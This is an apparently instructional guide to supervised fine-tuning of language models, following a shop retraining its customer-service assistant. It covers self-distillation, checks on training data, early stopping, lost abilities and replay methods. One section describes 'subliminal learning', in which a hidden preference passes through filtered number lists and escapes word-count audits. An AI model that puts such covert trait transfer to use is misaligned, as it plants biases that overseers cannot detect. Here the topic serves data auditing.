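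SDFT does poorly in the table, where it left the Llama model worse at tool use than before. Part of the disagreement may come from tuning, since Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for all three methods, whereas SDFT's inventors searched for good settings for each. But on recent news, which was almost entirely new to the models, SDFT reached 6% to 10% accuracy and SFT 36% to 48%. Shi and colleagues also found that SDFT taught fewer new facts than SFT, gaining 8.5 points against 15.2. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a student without the facts writes wrong answers, and the teacher then has to supply targets for continuing them. This problem doesn't arise with an apology, because the shop's assistant can already write one.

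### When self-distillation harms reasoning

Correct answers can still teach a model a bad way of reaching them. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 write two sets of 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model wrote one set unaided and the other with a full solution in its prompt. The researchers then removed the solutions from the prompts and ran ordinary SFT on each set.

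| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written unaided | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in the prompt | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The model hesitated far less when its prompt included the solution. In a separate test on 100 problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared an average of 182.5 times in each unaided answer and 8.8 times in each guided one. Kim and colleagues argue that the student learned to write as confidently as if it also had the solution, and so stopped catching its own mistakes. The guided training answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of losing hesitation from the effect of losing other reasoning.

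On-policy self-distillation did similar damage when the teacher's prompt contained the full solution, lowering the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%. Leaving the long reasoning out of that solution reduced the harm. This may explain why SDFT did well on a set of medical questions whose reference answers contained no reasoning, so the teacher had to generate the reasoning itself. On those questions, SDFT raised the accuracy of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 31.2% to 43.7%, while plain SFT lowered it to 23.5%.

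The solution may not be what helps. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared teachers with and without the solution on competition mathematics. The largest gains came when the teacher ran in Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer, and the student did not. In that setup, students of teachers without the solution scored 15.2 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion.

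On tasks that take many steps, the student can end up failing every time. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate fell from 13.3% after five steps of on-policy self-distillation to zero after fifteen. A developer who wants to change only the style of a reasoning model's replies should let it reason unaided and rerun its mathematics tests afterwards.

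### What else the answers carry

Answers can keep traces of a prompt even after it is removed from the training data. Student models trained with SDFT sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because their teachers had been answering from one. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the phrase by excluding the first few tokens of each answer from the loss, which they describe as a heuristic fix. Such a habit can grow when a developer uses one model's answers to train the next, as in the goblin feedback loop described in the section on detecting over-application.

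A filter on training answers misses errors it doesn't test for. If it checks only the final number, it keeps answers that reach the right number through bad reasoning. Checking customer replies only for the word "Sorry" lets through a reply with an invented delivery date.

Generated answers are also less varied than they look. If the developer samples 16 answers per prompt and keeps every correct one, an easy prompt might contribute 15 answers and a hard prompt only one, so training concentrates on what the model could already do. Keeping the same number of answers for each prompt avoids this. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, identifies the progressive narrowing of a model's reasoning paths as the method's dominant failure. But this narrowing isn't inevitable. Models trained with SDFT still outperformed the original model when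 given up to 128 attempts at each problem, and that gain would not have persisted if training had merely concentrated on a few familiar answers.

Answers can even carry traits that no reader would find in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a Qwen model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw out every reply that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, under Qwen's usual system prompt, and asked it for its favourite animal. When the animal was a wolf and the LoRA rank was 32, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

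Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on shared starting weights. Suppose training has changed a generator's weights by a small amount Δ, and a matrix J converts small weight changes into changes in the outputs on number prompts. The generator's outputs then differ from the original model's by JΔ. If a copy of the original takes one small step towards those outputs, using a squared-error loss, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The copy therefore can't move away from the generator's change, and generally moves towards it, although the prompts have nothing to do with animals. A model with other starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. (Nor does it strictly cover a generator that differs only in its system prompt.)

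Later experiments support this as a tendency, but not as a rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers when a Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by an OLMo model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between models with different starting weights when results for six preferences were pooled. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when both models derive from the same model, and cites work in which a broad range of prompts carried a trait across models.

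The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted generator in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer with full fine-tuning. When they removed the system prompt at test time, the wolf's share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. But a shop's assistant usually keeps the same system prompt in training and in use, and a small repair is often a LoRA, so the shop should generate its answers under a prompt that asks only for the apology.

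### Checking the batch

The most useful comparison for a new batch of answers is the old model's replies to the same prompts. Generating these replies for 300 complaints costs almost nothing, and the model may learn any difference between the two sets.

Correctness is the first thing to check. Software can compare every order number and delivery date with the shop's records, and staff can check everything else in a random sample of replies. If they read 60 of the 300 replies and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 300 contain one.

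A reply that appears twenty times in the training set gets twenty times the weight. Exact copies are easy to find. A search for replies that share a run of, say, eight words will catch most near-copies, as well as any stock sentence that the generator puts in half the batch. The shop should also run this search between the training prompts and the test prompts, because a test on a complaint the model has already seen measures memorization.

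Answer length needs a separate check because models readily copy it. Shi and colleagues trained models on new facts with answers of about 30 tokens, whereas the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After SFT, the median reply to a set of unrelated instructions fell from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. If the shop's new replies have a median of 25 words and the old ones 80, the shop should lengthen the new ones before training, unless short replies are part of the repair.

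The shop can count how often each word appears per thousand words in both sets and sort by the ratio. "Sorry" should come first. If "rest assured" or "valued customer" comes second, staff have found a habit while it is still easy to delete. Words that have become rare are worth checking too. In Kim and colleagues' test, the hesitation words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to 4.7, even after allowing for the shorter answers, and checking only the final answers would have missed the drop.

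Counting words in the training answers would not have revealed the generator's wolf bias. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that the gradients from such data correlate with the vector they used to create the bias. They suggest that this could become an auditing method, but they knew which bias to look for. The shop can at least record which model and prompt produced each answer, so that if something odd turns up after training, it can drop everything from that source and train again.

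## Setting the training run and detecting over-fitting

Once the 300 answers have passed these checks, the shop has to decide how long to train on them. If it stops too early, the assistant will still recite the tracking status. If it trains for too long, the assistant may memorize the 300 complaints and do no better on new ones. To find out when to stop, the shop needs complaints that the assistant isn't trained on.

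### Dividing the examples

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to compare settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during the run. They leave the test set unused until they have picked a checkpoint, then use it to measure that checkpoint's final score. The shop might use 240 complaints for training and 30 for each of the other sets.

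The test set has to be separate because the winner of any comparison tends to have been lucky. Suppose ten checkpoints would each handle 90% of all possible complaints correctly. If their results on the 30 validation complaints were independent, the best of the ten would score about 97% on average. (Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller.)

Near-copies of a prompt must also stay in the same set. Suppose the shop had only 60 real complaints and asked a model to rephrase them until it had five versions of each. If it split all 300 at random, more than 99% of the validation and test complaints would have another version in the training set, so a model that had only memorised its training complaints would seem to handle new ones. Keeping all five versions of a complaint in the same set prevents this, but it leaves only six original complaints in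 the test set. That is too few for a reliable test, so the shop would do better to collect more real complaints.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, divided InstructGPT's prompts by user, so nobody who wrote a training prompt also wrote a validation or test prompt. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and took at most 200 from each user. The shop can likewise divide its complaints by customer, since someone whose sofa is late may well write twice.

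### Choosing the number of epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set. The shop's 240 examples, in batches of eight, give 30 weight updates per epoch. The learning rate, which scales each update, also matters, partly because it affects general ability, which the next section covers. The figures below are invented. The last column counts the validation complaints that received a good reply.

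| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Good replies out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.67 | 27 |

The training loss falls at every epoch, but the validation loss falls only until epoch 2 and then rises. Raising e to the power of minus the loss converts it to a typical token probability. This probability rises from 0.39 at epoch 2 to 0.79 at epoch 5 for the training answers, but falls from 0.27 to 0.19 for the validation answers. The model gets much better at predicting the answers it has seen and worse at predicting the others, which is the standard sign of over-fitting. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, when the validation results stop improving. The shop would keep the epoch 2 checkpoint if it judged by validation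 loss.

Epoch 3 gives 28 good replies out of 30, against 25 for the checkpoint with slightly lower validation loss, and no later epoch does better. A difference of three replies could be luck, so staff should read both sets. If they agree that the replies from epoch 3 are better, the shop should keep that checkpoint despite its higher loss.

The loss can rise while the replies improve because it depends only on the probability the model gives to the exact wording of the reference answer. Suppose eight in ten validation answers open with "Sorry" and two with "Apologies". At epoch 2, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70 and "Apologies" 0.20, so it apologises 90% of the time. Its average loss on the first token is 0.61. At epoch 4, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01. The model now apologises 98% of the time, but its average loss has risen to 0.95 because the loss is very high when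 the reference answer opens with "Apologies".

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs. Validation loss showed over-fitting after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. They chose the final checkpoint by its reward model score. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that answer questions over several steps. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but the checkpoint that solved the most development questions always came from epoch 3 or later.

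In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) took repetition much further. They trained base models on long step-by-step reasoning, with one example per update, and compared runs with the same number of updates. In 51,200 updates, a model could train on 51,200 examples once each, or on 400 examples 128 times each. The table shows average accuracy for runs of that length on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

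| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Validation loss kept rising as accuracy improved. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model's top prediction matches nearly every token in the training answers. That works for Olmo3, which levelled off at around 98%. But Qwen3-4B did best when it matched 96.1% of tokens and was already worse at 99.9%, so waiting for complete memorisation would have lowered its accuracy.

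Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo3 finished its answer in only 24% of attempts after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished attempt can't score. An assistant that already writes complete replies has less to gain from repetition. A small dataset is also not better in itself. When Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of epochs at 16 and raised the number of mathematics examples from 400 to 1,600, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5%.

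Results on ordinary business tasks favour shorter runs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four customer datasets at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, for *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Beyond about two epochs, validation loss rose, a judge's scores for the replies did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but didn't make a longer run worthwhile. These tasks are more like the shop's than competition mathematics is. However, Baseten had refined every training answer until it passed the judge, so results might differ with messier data.

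O'Neill and colleagues also found that lower validation loss correlated with higher judged quality across runs of the same model on the same dataset. Their main runs lasted one epoch, so this result supports using validation loss to choose between settings more than to choose the number of epochs.

Choosing a checkpoint by its replies may not gain much either. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared two rules that scored generated answers with choosing by validation loss. The rules did better by 0.71 and 0.85 percentage points, but the researchers couldn't establish that they beat keeping the last checkpoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, uses three epochs in its example settings, and the shop could start there and save a checkpoint after each one. With a larger dataset, the best checkpoint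 can come before the first epoch ends. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to give feedback on answers, saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and got the best validation result at step 1,400 of 1,858.

### Signs in the answers

Copied phrases are the easiest sign of over-fitting to find. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book, 2025) describes the output of an over-fitted model as "template-shaped slop". The shop can search the replies to its validation complaints for runs of eight words that also occur in the training answers. It should run the same search on the old model's replies to rule out phrases that any assistant for this shop would write, such as "You can track your parcel here". Copied details are stronger evidence. If a customer writes about a lamp and the reply apologises for a late armchair, the armchair probably came from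 a training example.

To check for lost variety, the shop can sample 20 replies to the same complaint from the old model and the new one, and count the different openings and closings. It should expect some narrowing, since every reply now has to apologise, but the rest of the reply should vary about as much as before. Kopiczko and colleagues may have seen a loss of variety in Qwen3-8B. Between 16 and 32 epochs, its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 37.6% to 36.2%, but the share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 70.9% to 61.6%. Its attempts may have become more alike, so that when one failed, the others did too.

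A model is overconfident when it gives its answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. The shop can show the model an order record, ask whether the parcel is late, and read off the probability of "yes". If 100 records each get a probability of about 0.95 but only 70 of the parcels are late, the model is overconfident. SFT encourages this because its target for every reference token is a probability of 1. Overconfidence can also explain why validation loss rises while the replies stay just as good.

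The most informative test is to reword the prompts. Staff can rewrite 30 training complaints without changing their meaning, then compare the model's replies to both versions. If 29 of the originals get a good reply but only 18 of the rewrites do, the model has over-fitted to the wording of the complaints.

Adding more answers to the same prompts is a poor remedy, at least when the model writes them itself. Wu and colleagues compared methods that repeatedly trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own output. Methods that generated only new answers to the existing prompts fell below the original model within four rounds, while those that also generated new prompts stayed above it. With only about 120 coding problems, ordinary SFT did not measurably improve the score (72.4% before training, 71.6% after).

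### Facts the model didn't know

Facts that are new to the model are a particular cause of over-fitting. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten prompts and collected 17 answers to each prompt, one by taking the most likely token at each step and 16 by random sampling. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

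The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on the development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference to the results. When training continued on a set made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On the facts the model had known best before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

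Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to results from every epoch and every mixture:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here accuracy is in per cent, |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If the model learns unknown examples equal to another tenth of the training set, accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.86. The drop in accuracy also extended to kinds of question absent from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of answering questions without the knowledge to do so.

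Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" prevented the later decline. When half the training questions were unknown, the model correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, whether training stopped early or late. But with early stopping it attempted only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary training. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

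The experiments used one model and short answers, and measured hallucination by counting wrong answers. Later work broadly agrees. Ren and colleagues (2024) obtained consistent results with multiple-choice questions, according to Gekhman and colleagues, and the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had already learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings about how the errors arise. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's reply to a question it can't answer imitates the training answers to unknown questions. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answer words become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

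An apology adds no new facts, but other parts of a training answer may. If a reply says the parcel will arrive on Tuesday and the prompt doesn't mention Tuesday, training teaches the assistant to make up delivery days, even if the shop has checked the date against its records. The shop should therefore also include the order record in each training prompt, as it would in real use.

### Whether SFT only memorises

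Many researchers hold that SFT memorises its examples while RL learns rules that transfer. The best-known evidence is from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "slightly right".

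The researchers first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the changed rules, as the share of games solved in GeneralPoints and the share of correct steps in V-IRL.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
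| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is strong evidence that SFT can destroy a model's ability to follow a changed instruction. The evidence for RL has more caveats. Every RL run without prior SFT failed because the base model's answers were too disorganised to score. RL also couldn't recover a checkpoint that SFT had badly over-fitted. Its advantage depended partly on feedback, because a checking program flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. On the text version of the card game, RL gained 5.99 points with ten checks and 0.48 with one.

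Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checking program's replies. Performance under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause, whatever the data. But this experiment varied the mistakes and not the rule, so a model could still ignore the rule without increasing its loss.

Besides the Sokoban experiments described earlier, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on the same card game. They varied the rule for face cards across prompts, for example by counting them all as 8 or counting them as 7, 8 and 9. Some training demonstrations contained only the solution, and others included a chain of thought (written-out reasoning). The table shows success rates for the Llama model.

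| Training | Original rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rule raised success from zero to 64% when face cards counted as 5, a value that no training prompt had given them. It hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which requires arithmetic with numbers larger than any in training. Including reasoning in the answers solved most of that problem, even when the rule in the training prompts never changed. In Sokoban, the Llama model succeeded only 32% of the time with reasoning alone when letters replaced the names of the moves, and adding varied names raised this to 95%.

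These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they are weaker support for Lin and colleagues' claim that SFT can match RL. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, so their best SFT models depended partly on RL. Their RL run with Llama on Sokoban went poorly, reaching only 43% on the original puzzle, while RL did better than SFT on the card game with five cards. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests they report, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

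Their explanation, that the model ignores whatever never changes in the prompt, also doesn't fit every case. A model that kept using the old card values should do well when scored by those values. When the researchers scored the models trained on answers alone this way, the Llama model got 68%, but the Qwen model got 1%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also attributes the gap to data and proposes filtering the training examples to narrow it.

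If all of the shop's 300 examples have the same system prompt, the assistant may learn to ignore it. The shop should vary the prompt's wording and some of its instructions, such as the reply length or the sign-off, and make sure each answer follows its version of the prompt. It can then test the assistant with an instruction that appears in no training example, such as a request to reply in two sentences, and check that the reply is two sentences long and includes an apology.

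## Checking for lost abilities and protecting them

The shop now has a checkpoint that apologises for parcels that weren't in its training data and still follows an unfamiliar instruction. The assistant also has to explain the warranty, work out refunds and answer in Spanish, and the complaints don't test those abilities. To check whether it has lost any of them, the shop has to give the old and new models the same questions. Some tests researchers commonly use for this would miss even a severe loss.

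### A loss that one benchmark missed

Shi and colleagues, whose replay experiments came up earlier, measured how learning new facts affects an assistant's other abilities. They used three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The facts came from technical documents on energy and engineering, or from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released. Each domain supplied 9,600 question-answer pairs for training and 512 reworded questions for testing. Each model trained on a domain's pairs once, in 300 updates of 32 pairs.

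That one pass did a lot of damage. The table averages the results of plain SFT over the six combinations of model and domain.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in score (points) | Median words per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
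| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 | none |

Scores on the four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. In the worst case, SmolLM3's score on the biomedical questions rose by 21 points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

The MMLU score barely changed because the researchers' scoring method didn't require the model to write anything. For each question, the software counts the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. A model that now answers everything in one short sentence can still rank four options as well as before.

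The models had copied the length of their short training answers, but length was only part of the problem. On IFEval, the pass rate fell by 11 points for instructions about length and by at least 55 points for instructions that specified a format, required certain openings and endings, or combined several constraints. Among questions the original models had answered correctly, Shi and colleagues found that the adapted models failed fewer than 20% when their answer was within 25% of the original's length, and a far larger share when it was much shorter or longer. The shop can therefore compare word counts as a quick early warning before anyone marks the replies.

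### Choosing tests that can fail

Many published results on forgetting rely on multiple-choice tests like MMLU. When Zhu and colleagues compared GCD with ordinary SFT, they scored four of their five general benchmarks by the probability the model gave each option, and only IFEval required written answers. If IFEval had fallen by 20 points and the others had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only four. The small differences they reported in general ability might therefore hide a larger loss in writing ability.

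The same pattern appears with other models and tasks. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions, tool use and American bar exam questions, and tested nine older abilities. Most of the loss was in code, mathematics, instruction following and two safety tests, all of which require written answers. Scores on the multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable.

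A test can also combine the new skill with an old one, so that the whole answer fails if either is missing. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which found that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points, gives the example of a mathematics problem with an added instruction to answer only in lowercase letters. The shop could use a complaint in Spanish about a late parcel, or a late-parcel complaint that also asks about the warranty.

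The shop might collect 200 ordinary questions from its records, leaving out any about late parcels, and have staff mark both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the old model gets 180 right and the new one 170. The strength of this evidence depends on how many individual replies changed. If 14 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Staff should read those 14 replies, because they may all have the same fault.

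### Erased, or answering differently?

A lower score doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying ability. Shi and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2025) for the view that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects a change in how a model responds. Zheng and colleagues called this "spurious forgetting".

The BIG-Bench Hard results allow a rough check. Across the six combinations, the original models gave 1,620 answers, and the scoring program could not find a final answer in 96 of them. After SFT, that number was 721. Correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571. Among the answers the program could read, the share that were correct fell from 76% to 64%. If that share had stayed at 76%, there would still have been about 470 fewer correct answers, which is four-fifths of the loss. Most of the decline therefore came with answers in an unreadable form.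 (This assumes that the questions with readable answers were neither easier nor harder than the rest.)

The remaining fifth could come from lost reasoning ability or from models now stating an answer without working it out. Joshi and colleagues suggest giving models multiple-choice versions of the written tests to separate lost knowledge from trouble expressing it. The shop can use a simpler check if the new assistant explains the warranty poorly. Staff can put two of the old model's replies in the prompt and ask again. A good answer means the ability is still there.

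The shop can't dismiss a loss just because only the model's manner of answering has changed, since customers still get a bad reply. The repair depends on the cause, though. Examples of ordinary replies may be enough to restore the old manner, but if the model has lost the warranty terms, the shop has to supply them through training or retrieval.

### Replaying the model's own answers

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, InstructReplay, trains the model on new facts while holding its other answers close to what they were. Before training, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once. The instructions are divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Training then minimises a combined loss:

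$$L = L_D + \lambda L_R$$

L_D is the ordinary SFT loss on the new facts. L_R is the replay loss, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in a saved answer:

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} KL\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here r is a general instruction, z is the original model's answer to it, and T is the number of tokens in that answer. The original model, p₀, stays fixed while p_θ trains, and the brackets denote the average over all saved answers. Each update uses 32 new facts and 32 saved answers, and λ is 0.25, so the replay loss counts a quarter as much as the loss on the facts.

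The replay loss uses the old model's probabilities as its targets, much as GCD uses its teacher's. Suppose that one sentence into explaining the warranty, the old model gives the end-of-answer marker a probability of 0.02. After some training on short answers, the new model gives it 0.60. The replay loss then pulls the marker's score down by 0.58, or 0.145 after multiplying by λ. The pull falls to zero as the probability returns to 0.02.

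Average scores on the five general benchmarks fell by 2.4 points with InstructReplay and 28.1 points with plain SFT, while the models learned the new facts about equally well. InstructReplay balanced learning and forgetting better than seven other methods in all six combinations, but its lead over the strongest of those methods was statistically clear only in the three biomedical combinations.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers changed what the model replayed.

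| Added to SFT on the new facts | Gain on new facts | Average fall on general tests | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| KL on the new training answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| KL on text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| SFT on the dataset's answers to general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 |
| SFT on the model's own answers to them | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
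| KL on the model's own answers to them | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 |

A KL penalty on the new training answers hardly helps, because it acts only where the model is supposed to change. It also covered about a tenth as many tokens as the other penalties, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Unprompted text works better but doesn't resemble a conversation with a user. The model's own answers to general instructions protect best. The dataset's answers to the same instructions lowered SmolLM3's MMLU score by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other, so even good replay answers can do harm if the model didn't write them.

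The last two rows are so close that the shop doesn't need a KL penalty. It can instead save the old assistant's replies to ordinary questions and mix them into the training set, which any fine-tuning service allows. The saved replies came to about 3 million tokens per model, roughly ten times as many as the new facts, but training on the biomedical articles still took no more than 2.22 GPU-hours per model. Raising λ to 4 reduced Qwen3's forgetting slightly further, but it also made the model learn a quarter less.

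Replay may protect only the abilities it covers. The general tests and the replayed instructions both included mathematics, code and instruction following, and Shi and colleagues did not test safety or long documents. The shop should therefore draw its replay prompts from its own traffic, including many about warranties and refunds and some in Spanish. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on much larger models.

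### Lowering the learning rate

A developer may be able to avoid much of the damage by making smaller updates. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to do medical calculations from patient notes, using about 10,000 examples with worked reasoning. General ability is the average score on IFEval, school mathematics problems and programming, all of which require written answers. The table shows medical accuracy, then general ability, averaged over the three models at two learning rates.

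| Method | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| SFT with less weight on unlikely tokens (TALR) | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 / 72.7 | 40.1 / 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 / 49.0 | 26.6 / 48.3 |

With plain SFT, the higher learning rate raised the medical task score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. A developer who looked only at the medical scores would have chosen the higher rate.

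Lin, Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose training lowers the loss on the new task by a fixed amount Δ. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on general text is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data, and λ now stands for the size of each step. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so this bound never guarantees that nothing will be lost. The researchers also derive that the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example. Four times as many improbable tokens would halve it. This fits their results on a shopping dataset, where models that had to output only a product label tolerated the higher rate, while models that also had to write out their reasoning did not.

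TALR, the method the paper proposes, follows from the same argument. It multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the token's current probability and τ is a number that the software recomputes for every batch. If τ is 1, a token with probability 0.90 keeps 90% of its weight and one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%, though a minimum weight prevents any token from dropping out. This helps when the improbable tokens are incidental wording. In the shop's case, the most improbable token is "Sorry", which is the word the fine-tuning is meant to teach, so TALR could slow the repair.

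Joshi and colleagues found that the learning rate matters in larger models too. On the chemistry questions, the run with the highest score gained 36.8 points but lost an average of 8.5 on the older abilities. Choosing the run by gain minus loss instead gave a gain of 34.6 points and a loss of 1.4. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but reduced the loss on the old ones by 9.27. Tests with a 14-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

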